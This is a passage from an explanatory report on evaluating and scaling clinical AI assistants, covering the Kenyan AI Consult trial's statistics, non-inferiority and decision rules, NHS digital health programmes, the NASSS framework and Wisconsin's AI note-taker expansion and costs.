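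| Both clinics | 17.9 of 986 (1.8%) | 25.8 of 1,178 (2.2%) |

The assistant lowers the treatment failure rate at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the assistant because most patients treated with it came from the clinic where treatment fails more often (Simpson's paradox).

Seven clinics supplied 65% of the AI Consult group's patients but only 27% of the comparison group's. Clinic differences alone could explain the reversal from a raw odds ratio of 1.08 to an adjusted 0.77 only if treatment failed about 2.5 times as often at those seven clinics as at the other nine, which is a large difference but a possible one. A few officers with unusually many failures could also explain some of the gap, because the raw rate counts every failure equally while the model attributes part of an officer's high rate to that officer. A table of failures by clinic and group would show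 which explanation is right.

The adjusted result is the better estimate because it compares more similar groups, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is fragile. The paper also reports that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Penda's earlier study avoided the problem by assigning half the officers in each clinic to use the assistant. Other evaluators should do the same and publish both the raw and the adjusted results.

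### Why the trial might have found no benefit

A tool can fail because it doesn't work in the setting or because people don't use it properly. *Adoption, reach, and implementation of a cancer education intervention* calls these intervention failure and implementation failure. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result* found evidence of both in a trial where a new way for family doctors to care for people with several long-term illnesses had not improved patients' quality of life. The Kenyan result has at least six possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

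**The advice was poor.** The audit of red alerts is evidence against this, but it covered only cases in which the assistant raised an alarm, so it cannot show how often the signal stayed green when something was wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an older version, which officers opened with a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found that 99% of its responses followed local guidelines, but 7.8% contained potentially harmful advice. To settle the question for the current version, independent clinicians would have to examine a random sample of patients, including those with a green signal, and compare their conclusions with the assistant's.

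**Officers did not follow the advice.** This explanation has the most direct support, since officers fully followed only about one red alert in five. The trial offered no incentives to use the advice, whereas Penda had coached officers and shown them their own figures in the earlier study. The 2024 audit suggests that officers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. In 67 of 115 cases of harmful advice (58%), at least part of it reached the final notes. The assistant helped reduce the risk in only 118 of the 547 notes that initially had a safety problem (22%). In Kano, too, health workers were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Better coaching might therefore need to teach officers to judge the advice as well as follow it. A trial could measure the effect of coaching by giving every officer AI Consult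 and coaching a random half.

**The comparison group may have learned from the assistant.** The configuration error affected too few visits to matter. Shared clinics are a greater concern because officers may have exchanged ideas, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier use of the assistant could matter even more. Officers at these 16 clinics had used the older version in 47% of visits in mid-2024, and many had probably used the newer one in the study that ended just before the trial. If they had learned lasting habits from it, the trial compared officers who kept the assistant with officers who had recently lost it. This is also an inference, because the paper does not report each officer's previous use. A trial in clinics that have never had AI Consult would avoid the problem.

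**Patients' outcomes had less room to improve than clinicians' decisions.** Treatment failed for only 2% of patients. Many had infections that often clear up without the right treatment, and only 1.5% were over 55. Penda audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, which may have left less to improve, but the 2024 audit still found a safety concern in 37% of officers' initial notes. A trial in sicker patients would be more informative. If treatment normally failed for 10% of them, about 8,500 patients would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.77, using the Penda trial's allowance for clustering.

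The trial's fourteen-day follow-up was long enough to see whether most infections improved but too short to see the benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. Njeri's patient might not have counted as a treatment failure even if she had sent him home, since his heart defect could have gone unnoticed for months. But a long-term benefit would normally begin with more diagnoses or better treatment, and the trial found no increase in diagnoses of high blood pressure or in the share of diagnosed patients who started treatment. Before paying for years of follow-up, an evaluator could check whether patients' blood pressure is better controlled after six months.

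**The trial was too small because the team assumed too large an effect.** They planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but few tools that only advise clinicians could be expected to halve the failure rate. The comparison group's failure rate was exactly the planned 2%, although Agweyu and colleagues say that failures were rarer than they had anticipated. Given the width of the final interval, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.77. An 80% chance would have required about 40,000 patients.

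For even rarer events, the paper cites an estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients. Michigan Public reports the figure as 139,000 and links it to treatment failure, but the paper refers to events such as hospitalisation and death. At the comparison group's rate of 0.37% for those two events, detecting an odds ratio of 0.77 would take about 144,000 patients, even before allowing for clustering. Only a national rollout or several trials measuring the same outcome could provide that many.

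The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, and officers' weak response to the alerts probably made the effect smaller. Neither point shows that a benefit exists. The interval makes a halving of treatment failure unlikely, and one could still reasonably conclude from the data that the assistant does nothing for patients in the first two weeks. At four cents a patient, though, even a small benefit would be cheap. If AI Consult prevented one treatment failure per 1,000 patients, each prevented failure would cost US$40 in model fees.

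It is easy to tailor an explanation to a disappointing result after seeing it. *Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015) therefore recommends analysing data on use and fidelity before anyone knows the outcomes, where possible, and stating clearly when an explanation came later. Before opening the outcome data, evaluators of an assistant would report how many officers followed its good advice and predict from that whether patients should have benefited.

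### Safety and non-inferiority

The abstract of the Kenyan paper says that AI Consult "was safe", and so does University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the Kenyan paper's discussion says that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that readers should not take the lack of a difference as evidence that the groups were equally safe.

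Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and six deaths) to AI Consult. This is reassuring about those cases, but reviewers can easily miss harm from a warning that never appeared, or from an officer who relaxed because the signal was green. Comparing the groups can detect such harm without anyone recognising it in an individual case, provided there are enough events. Among the patients analysed, 17 in the comparison group and 14 in the AI Consult group died or went to hospital, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The data are therefore compatible with a large reduction in these events and also with almost twice as many, or about 3.4 more per 1,000 patients.

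A non-inferiority trial is designed to show that a new approach is not unacceptably worse than the old one. Before the trial, the team chooses a margin, the largest worsening it would tolerate. It can claim non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of that margin. In an ordinary trial, a small sample makes a benefit harder to show but makes it easy to report "no significant difference" in harm. With a margin, a small sample also makes safety harder to show, because it produces a wide confidence interval that will usually cross the margin.

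The Kenyan team did not set a non-inferiority margin. Its interval estimate for treatment failure ran from 13 fewer to one more per 1,000 patients, so AI Consult would have met a margin of two more per 1,000. Choosing that margin now would prove little, because anyone who has seen the result can pick a margin it satisfies. The results for hospitalisation and death would have failed the same test. Showing that these events had risen by less than one per 1,000 would take about 114,000 patients, assuming equal true rates and ignoring clustering.

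The non-inferiority margin should depend on what the organisation gains in exchange for accepting a slightly worse result. Decentrialz, a trial directory, lists an Indian study of whether a nurse with a language model provides care of non-inferior quality to a doctor's. A slightly lower score might be acceptable where patients would otherwise have to travel far to see any doctor, but not in a city hospital with enough doctors. The study's outcome is a rating of clinical quality, so even a successful result would not show how patients fare.

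In a non-inferiority trial, poor implementation can also make an assistant appear harmless, because the groups will have similar outcomes if staff ignore it. Such a result is weak evidence of what would happen once staff began to rely on the assistant. The evaluator should therefore require a minimum level of use before accepting a claim of non-inferiority, and repeat the analysis among staff who reached it, although these staff may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

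### Deciding in advance what each result would mean

Before the trial starts, an organisation should write down how it will respond to each possible result. To do this, it needs to set the smallest benefit that would justify the assistant and the largest harm it would accept. For example, a clinic network might set the smallest worthwhile benefit at three fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and the largest acceptable harm at two more. It could then use the rules below, applying the first row that fits the result.

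| 95% interval for the change in failures per 1,000 | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below zero | −9 to −2 | Extend the rollout |
| Entirely above zero | +1 to +8 | Stop |
| Goes above +2 | −4 to +6 | Do not extend; keep the comparison group and collect more data |
| Goes below −3 | −13 to +1 | Check whether staff followed good advice; if not, change the support and test again; if so, run a larger trial |
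| Stays between −3 and +2 | −2 to +1 | Keep the assistant only if it clearly saves time or money |

The Kenyan interval of −13 to +1 would fall in the fourth row. If the network had also decided that officers should fully follow at least half of the red alerts, the observed 19.5% would have been a reason to change the support before paying for a larger trial. An organisation that cannot afford to enrol enough patients to apply these rules should choose a process measure that earlier research has linked to the outcome, and set its two limits for that measure.

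Serious harm needs a separate rule that applies during the trial. In Kenya, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. At the trial's overall rate, the board would have seen only about three serious events. Someone should therefore investigate each event individually, and the organisation should pause the assistant if its advice probably caused a death or serious injury.

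A simple count can supplement these reviews. If the groups are equal in size and the assistant has no effect on risk, the chance that at least nine of the first ten serious events occur in the assistant group is about 1%, so a rule to pause the trial at that point would rarely cause a false alarm. But if the assistant doubled the risk, the rule would be triggered only about 10% of the time, so passing this check does not show that the assistant is safe.

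The protocol should also fix the conditions for extending the trial. Adding patients because a result is close to significance raises the risk of a false positive. For example, testing at the usual 5% threshold halfway through and again at the end raises that risk to about 8%. The evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance how many times to test the data and setting a stricter threshold for each test. The Kenyan team had no formal rule for stopping early if the assistant proved effective. After simulations showed how many patients it would need to study rare events, the team consulted the organisations involved and decided not to extend the trial.

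## Deciding whether to keep and scale the assistant

A trial shows what an assistant did for one group of staff over a few months, often with a research team on hand. The organisation then has to decide whether to buy the assistant for everyone, change it, wait or stop. Many digital health programmes have failed at this stage. Three from England's National Health Service (NHS) are unusually well documented because auditors and independent researchers examined them. None involved an AI assistant, but their planners faced the same decision.

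### The National Programme for IT

The government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002 and promised every NHS patient an electronic record by 2010. *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (National Audit Office, 2011) puts the planned cost at £11.4 billion, of which the government had spent £6.4 billion by March 2011. Some of it worked. National systems, including a broadband network and a way to share X-rays, had cost £2 billion and were almost complete.

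The detailed care records, which would hold each patient's full medical history, went much worse. The table shows how many organisations the government's contracts covered and how many had received a system by March 2011. A trust is an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or other services.

| Type of organisation | Original contracts | Contracts in 2011 | Systems delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute hospital trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
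| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| General practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Delivery to ambulance trusts looks complete only because the Department of Health had cut the contracts from 11 to 6. The hospital count is uncertain because the audit's text gives a higher figure for one region than its table does. The higher figure would raise the total from 19 to 25, still only one in seven of the hospital trusts in the original plan.

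The department's own measure of progress was more favourable because it counted a function as finished once it worked in one place, such as a single ward. By that measure, 91% of the functions of the hospital system in London and the South had been shown to work. A company would make the same mistake if it reported that its assistant can summarise contracts when only one team had used it to do so.

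The auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records was not value for money. The department replied that it paid suppliers only for systems that trusts had verified, and that more than half of England's trusts had received one. The auditors did not measure how those systems affected patients, so the audit is strong evidence about delivery and cost but not about benefit.

Suppliers had to customise the software for individual trusts more than planned, and serious faults made staff more resistant. *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (Public Accounts Committee, 2013) adds that officials underestimated how hard it would be to persuade trusts to take nationally bought systems and then get people to use them properly.

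The contracts made it expensive to change course. In London, the department halved the number of hospital systems and dropped general practices and ambulances, but saved only £73 million of £1,021 million. In the North and Midlands, it had promised 160 trusts as customers to a supplier, CSC, and could not find them, which weakened its position when CSC fell behind. By 2013 the department expected 22 trusts to take CSC's system at a cost of £572 million, or £26 million each.

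The government announced in September 2011 that it would break up the programme. According to the National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement*, the department still forecast lifetime benefits of £10.7 billion against costs of £9.8 billion. About £6.6 billion of those benefits had yet to be achieved, and losing one-seventh of them would eliminate the surplus. The £9.8 billion excluded the future cost of CSC's system.

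### HealthSpace

HealthSpace, a website where patients could keep their own health records, began as part of the same programme. A basic account let people enter readings such as their blood pressure. An advanced account also let them see a summary of their medical record and, in a few places, send messages to their doctor. Officials expected HealthSpace to personalise care, give patients more control and lower costs. They forecast that 5% to 10% of people over 16 would open an advanced account.

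*Adoption, non-adoption, and abandonment of a personal electronic health record* (Greenhalgh, Hinder and colleagues, 2010) followed HealthSpace for three years and counted how many of the people invited reached each step.

| Step towards an advanced account | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received a letter of invitation | 2,442,215 | 100% |
| Downloaded the form | 11,953 | 0.49% |
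| Took the form to an NHS office | 3,933 | 0.16% |
| Activated the account | 2,913 | 0.12% |

The paper reports 0.13% for the last step, which does not quite match its own counts. By either figure, uptake was about a fortieth of the lowest forecast.

The uptake figures support the researchers' view that easier registration would not have saved HealthSpace. Applicants had to show three identity documents in person, and three-quarters of the people who downloaded the form never finished registering. But if everyone who downloaded it had finished, uptake would still have been only 0.49%, a tenth of the lowest forecast.

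The researchers found more basic problems when they watched people use HealthSpace. All 21 people who tried a basic account were disappointed to find an empty record that they had to fill in themselves, and none entered any health data. In three general practices with about 30,000 patients, fewer than 100 showed interest in messaging their doctor over six months, even though the three doctors offering it were enthusiasts. Most of the people observed had tried HealthSpace only because the researchers asked them to, so their reactions may not be typical of people who chose it, though this limitation does not apply to the uptake figures.

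Greenhalgh and colleagues compare HealthSpace with a similar service run by Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer and care provider. Of Kaiser's 8.7 million members, 2.4 million had joined the service. They could see test results and prescriptions that were already in their records, and Kaiser's doctors were paid for answering email, an incentive that English doctors did not have.

HealthSpace's planners wrote a long risk assessment that considered whether there would be enough staff to process applications, but not whether patients would be interested. In 2008 the department declined to approve a business case for an extended version, which the researchers understood to cost £98 million, and later approved one year of a smaller version costing £18 million. *Sustainable Adoption of Digital Health Innovations* reports that the programme ended because so few people opened an account.

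### A telehealth trial and a target of three million users

HealthSpace went national without a trial, but telehealth was tested in a large one. Telehealth lets people with long-term illnesses take measurements at home and send them to health staff. In the Whole System Demonstrator trial, researchers randomised general practices to offer telehealth or usual care. *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* covers 3,230 people with diabetes, lung disease or heart failure at 179 practices. *Impact of At-Home Telemonitoring on Health Services Expenditure and Hospital Admissions* lists the trial's headline results, including 45% lower mortality, 20% fewer emergency admissions and 8% lower hospital charges.

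These figures justified further work, but they came with three reservations:

- Emergency admissions in the comparison group rose shortly after people joined. In a later note on *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality*, the researchers acknowledge concerns that the trial itself may have produced part of the difference.
- Only some patients wanted to take part. *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research* reports that the team wrote to 15,171 people, of whom 5,279 agreed to a visit and 3,230 (21%) joined.
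- Telehealth cost more than it saved. Henderson (2013) put its cost at £92,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a measure equal to one year in full health. The chance that it was worth buying at £30,000, a common limit in England, was 11%. The figure fell to £12,000 only if equipment became 80% cheaper and services ran at full capacity.

A companion trial tested telecare, such as home alarms and sensors, with 2,600 people with social care needs. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* reports that 46.8% of the telecare group went into hospital within a year, compared with 49.2% of the comparison group. The odds ratio was 0.90 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.07), so the trial did not clearly show a benefit.

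The government nevertheless aimed to have three million people using telehealth or telecare by 2017, about 500 times as many as had joined the two trials. Its campaign, 3millionlives, was already running when Henderson's results appeared in March 2013. Seven "pathfinder" areas were supposed to reach 100,000 telehealth users by the end of that year, according to Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder programme under review*. Only one had invited bids from suppliers, and it gave up in September because no supplier would share the financial risk.

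Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder project put out of misery* quotes an NHS official who blamed a lack of support for the seven areas and a reorganisation that had moved key staff. By October 2014 the campaign had changed its name and direction. The large trial had measured the effects of telehealth on people who agreed to have it, but the campaign depended on recruiting many more people, finding willing suppliers and keeping local staff in place.

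### The NASSS framework

In *Beyond Adoption* (2017), Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues developed NASSS, a framework for judging whether a health technology is likely to spread and last. The name stands for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. The team reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and studied six technology programmes in the UK for up to three years, with more than 400 hours of observation and 165 interviews.

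The framework has seven domains: the illness, the technology, its value, the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider context, and adaptation over time. Users grade the questions in each domain as simple, complicated or complex. Something simple is predictable and has few parts. Something complicated has many interacting parts, but people can work it out with enough effort. Something complex keeps changing in ways nobody can fully predict. For example, training staff to use new software is complicated, while introducing software that threatens their professional identity is complex.

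In the six programmes, complicated problems made progress difficult but not impossible. Programmes with complexity in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine. Satellite tracking for people with dementia who wander was one of the harder cases. Every user needed a different arrangement of devices, relatives and call centres, and only three of the seven people who started were still using a tracker at the end of the 18-month study.

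Two products that help families organise care for a relative show how much training, advertising and support matter to uptake. The maker of one assumed that nobody would need training, and the researchers never found more than a handful of families using it. A carers' charity designed the other with families, advertised it and ran a helpdesk, and more than 1,000 families were using it by the time of the study.

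### Grading Wisconsin's note-taker

The next table applies NASSS to the AI note-taker at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The facts come from the trial, but the grades are illustrative, and the Wisconsin team did not assign them.

| Domain | What matters for the note-taker | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Mostly routine outpatient visits, 92% of them in person; 98% of patients preferred English | Simple |
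| Technology | Runs only on Apple devices, needs a link to the record system, and can change without notice | Complicated |
| Value | Less burnout and less time on notes, but no established benefit to patients' health | Complicated |
| Adopters | Clinicians must learn to check drafts; patients must agree to recording, and only 22 refused; human scribes may lose work | Complicated for clinicians, simple for patients, complex for scribes |
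| Organisation | One health system with its own data and research staff, but a recurring licence fee | Complicated |
| Wider context | Rules on recording and billing, and unions that may want a say | Complicated |
| Adaptation over time | Staff can track problems and repair templates, but only the vendor can change the model | Complicated |

Most of these grades are "complicated", which suggests that expansion would take work but is feasible. The exception is the position of human scribes, because a risk of job loss counts as "complex" under NASSS. But scribes have little power to stop a rollout, whereas doctors who felt equally threatened could leave the tool off.

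The same product would get different grades in other settings. On a ward where several people talk at once in two languages, the illness domain would no longer be simple. Slow internet connections could make the technology domain complex, as they may have in the Thai eye-screening clinics. A hospital should therefore grade its own setting rather than copy Wisconsin's grades.

Managers cannot use NASSS to estimate how likely a programme is to fail. Greenhalgh and colleagues warn against using it as a checklist or formula, and do not think it can firmly predict which domain will be decisive. The six programmes helped shape the framework, so they are not an independent test of it. Even six correct predictions for six new programmes would be consistent with a true accuracy as low as 54%. Two managers might also grade the same assistant differently, and someone who already knows that a programme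 failed will easily find complexity in it.

Researchers have begun to apply NASSS to AI. *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* (2025) used the seven domains to sort interview questions and findings about software that monitors older people's daily routines. This is sensible, since using the domains helps interviewers remember to ask about funding or family carers as well as the software. The study did not test whether the NASSS grades predict anything.

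A better way to use NASSS before expanding is to have several people, including someone who dislikes the assistant, grade it separately and then discuss where they disagree. For each domain they grade as complex, the organisation should either simplify the plan or name the person who will manage the complexity.

### Wisconsin's expansion from 66 to 556 users

After its trial, Wisconsin's health system made the note-taker much more widely available. Afshar and Baumann reported the following figures in January 2026:

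- 556 clinicians had the tool, up from 66 in the trial, and the target was 800.
- Clinicians had created 208,447 notes with it and used it for 64.2% of the notes for which it was suitable.
- The number of clinicians using virtual scribes, people who write notes remotely, had fallen from 250 to 35. Spending on them was down by $4.4 million.
- The health system had cut its budget by $2 million for the 2025–26 financial year, using savings on scribes.

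By May the system had more than 600 licences, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies* (2026).

These figures are good evidence that the note-taker spread beyond its first volunteers, which HealthSpace and the telehealth pathfinders never did. They cannot show that it still reduces burnout, because the expansion had no comparison group like the clinicians who were waiting for the note-taker during the first 12 weeks of the trial. If burnout fell in 2026, the cause could be the note-taker, better staffing or the departure of the most exhausted clinicians.

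The 64.2% is also hard to compare with the trial's 71%, because it is a share of all suitable notes, while the trial reported the median clinician's rate of use. A decline among the earliest users may also not show in the overall figure. If everyone wrote the same number of notes, and the original 66 had dropped from 71% to 50% while the 490 newcomers averaged 66%, the total would still be about 64%.

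The new users may be more likely than the trial's participants to have worked with scribes. Only 12 of the 66 participants had used scribes before the trial, and anyone unwilling to give up a scribe could not join. If the 215 clinicians who stopped using virtual scribes all moved to the AI tool, they would make up 44% of the new users. An AI draft removes work for clinicians who used to type every note, but it may add the job of correcting notes for those whose scribes wrote them. The trial's average effect on burnout may therefore not apply to former scribe users, the group that produced most of the financial savings.

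A hospital without human scribes could not expect savings of this kind. The $4.4 million works out at about $20,000 per clinician who stopped using a scribe. The published figures do not include the price of the AI licences. If the $2 million budget cut is what remained after paying for the tool, the tool cost about $2.4 million, but that is only one possible reading.

### Measuring whether the effect lasts

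*Comparing multi-level and system-level strategies for the sustainability-implementation phase* (Moise, Duran and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of sustainability in which people continue to use a programme and it continues to produce the intended results. An evaluator of an assistant needs to measure both, because staff may keep using an assistant that no longer saves time, or stop using one that would still help them.

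Follow-up should start when the research team stops coaching and answering questions. The evaluator should record that date and repeat the original measurements six and twelve months later. Trials often end too early for this. The effect in the Wisconsin trial held steady throughout, but the trial lasted only 24 weeks. Rotenstein and colleagues followed clinicians for more than two years, but their average saving combines recent adopters with longer-standing ones. Readers need savings broken down by time since adoption to tell whether they last.

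The evaluator should also follow the first users as a fixed group, including those who stop. If 66 people started and 40 still use the assistant for most suitable tasks after a year, the evaluator should report 40 out of 66, however many colleagues have joined since. Counting accounts is not enough, because people may have accounts they don't use. One person interviewed about HealthSpace compared it to a "sleeping gym membership" because people registered, looked once and lost interest.

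Results from sites that never had research staff best predict how a wider rollout will go. An organisation could give ten new offices only the standard training and the ordinary helpdesk, then compare their use and error rates with those of the trial sites. If the new offices do much worse, the trial's result depended partly on the extra support that came with it. The organisation would then have to pay for that support permanently or expect a smaller benefit.

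Researchers can also randomise the support once a programme is established. Moise and colleagues did this at five New York clinics that already had a programme for treating depression in primary care. All the clinics' mental health staff met regularly to solve problems, and a random half of 44 primary care clinicians received training, reminders and feedback on their own performance. The main outcome was the share of eligible patients who started or stepped up treatment within four months.

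| Patients who started or stepped up treatment | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings only | 30.4% | 44.9% |
| Meetings plus support for clinicians | 30.0% | 39.1% |

The extra support did not help. The odds ratio was 0.78 (95% interval 0.49 to 1.22), so at best it might have raised the share by about five percentage points. Both groups improved, but the meetings may not be the reason, because both groups had them and the year before fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers still found that clinicians' fading involvement was a major obstacle. An employer whose staff are losing interest in an assistant should therefore not assume that more reminders will revive it, and can test this cheaply by sending reminders to a random half of the staff.

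### Keeping a comparison group after the trial

An organisation that expands in stages can keep measuring the assistant's effect by assigning start dates at random. When Wisconsin had 556 users and a target of 800, it had 244 people still to add, nearly four times as many as had taken part in the trial. If a random half had started six months before the rest, with one survey before and one after, the comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations, less than half the effect on burnout in the trial. This calculation assumes the same correlation between surveys as in the original plan.

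If nearly everyone will start using the assistant at once, a small, randomly chosen group can wait and serve as a comparison. Holding back 50 of 500 people gives about as much precision as a trial of 180 people split equally. That is enough to measure outcomes such as time and burnout, but far too few people to detect rare harms.

Taking the assistant away from people who already use it is harder. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten of the trial's participants, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the assistant. Such people would probably report more burnout simply because they were angry. It is fairer to ask for volunteers, randomly choose which weeks they work without the assistant, and rely on logs and checks of their work. Those weeks can also reveal whether the volunteers have lost skill.

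Withholding an assistant is fair only if the organisation is still unsure of its benefit, the wait is short and people can do the work safely without it. It would be unfair, for example, to withhold a warning system that has clearly prevented serious prescribing errors. An organisation can usually withhold a note-taking assistant that saves 20 minutes a day if it tells staff about the plan in advance and sets a fixed date for those who wait to get the tool.

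### Counting the full running cost

Telehealth lowered hospital charges but cost more overall, because the equipment and staff cost more than it saved. In their 2026 commentary *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, Maw, Pandita and Burden argue that use alone does not make AI in hospitals a success, and call for economic evaluations alongside continued monitoring of workload and outcomes.

The following yearly budget for 500 clinicians uses invented prices:

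| Item | Cost per year (invented) |
|---|---|
| Licences at $2,500 each | $1,250,000 |
| Two people to train and support users | $250,000 |
| Checks on a sample of notes, and drift monitoring | $100,000 |
| Security and links to the record system | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,700,000, or $3,400 per clinician |

A budget that listed only licences would omit more than a quarter of the cost. If the assistant saves each clinician 22 minutes a day, as in Wisconsin, that comes to about 73 hours over a year of 200 working days, at a cost of $46 per hour saved.

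Time spent reviewing drafts can change this figure. Edits made in the medical record usually appear in its logs, but reading a draft in the vendor's app may not. If clinicians spend four unrecorded minutes a day reading drafts in the app, the real saving is 18 minutes a day, or 60 hours a year, and each hour saved costs $57. The evaluator should time a few clinicians in person to measure this unrecorded work.

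When an assistant saves time, the organisation's spending falls only if it stops paying for something, as Wisconsin did with scribes, and its income rises only if clinicians see more patients. If clinicians go home earlier instead, they benefit but their employer's spending does not fall. The budget should list these effects separately and count only savings that have already happened. The National Programme's accounts looked favourable because they included billions of pounds of future benefits.

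### Expand, adapt, hold or withdraw

The table sets out the evidence that each choice needs. Managers should settle in advance what counts as "enough" use and an "acceptable" cost.

| Decision | Effect | Use | Cost and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | A randomised comparison shows a worthwhile benefit for staff and work like those at the new sites | First users still use it enough six months after support ends, and so do sites that had no research staff | Full cost is acceptable, and no serious harm remains unexplained |
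| Adapt and re-test | A worthwhile benefit is still possible, or appears only for some tasks | Use or fidelity is low for a reason that someone can fix | Cost would be acceptable if the repair worked |
| Hold at the present size | The only evidence is a survey or a before-and-after comparison, or a major update has made the trial out of date | Nobody yet knows what happens after support ends | Current users can continue safely, and the contract does not force an expansion |
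| Withdraw | The results rule out a worthwhile benefit, or show harm | First users stop even after repairs | The cost exceeds even the most favourable plausible benefit, or the assistant has probably caused serious harm that nobody can prevent |

An organisation should expand the assistant only if it meets every condition in the expansion row, but any one of the withdrawal conditions can be enough to justify withdrawing it. Good survey results do not outweigh serious harm, and high use does not make up for a lack of benefit.

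The right decision may differ between groups in the same organisation. The trial gave Wisconsin good reason to expand the note-taker to outpatient clinicians who typed their own notes, while continuing to measure use and cost. For clinicians who had relied on a human scribe, Wisconsin had evidence of savings but little evidence about workload. It could have filled that gap by surveying these clinicians before and after the change and moving them to the note-taker in random order.

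The contract should leave all four choices open. An organisation should not make the Department of Health's mistake with CSC of promising a vendor more users than it can deliver, and it should negotiate a price that falls if it gives up licences. It also needs a way to do the work without the assistant. Only 35 clinicians in Wisconsin's health system still use virtual scribes, so the system would have to find help for many of the other 215 if the AI note-taker became too expensive or stopped working well. A hospital in that position should keep its scribe contract open until the note-taker has stayed in ordinary use for a full year.
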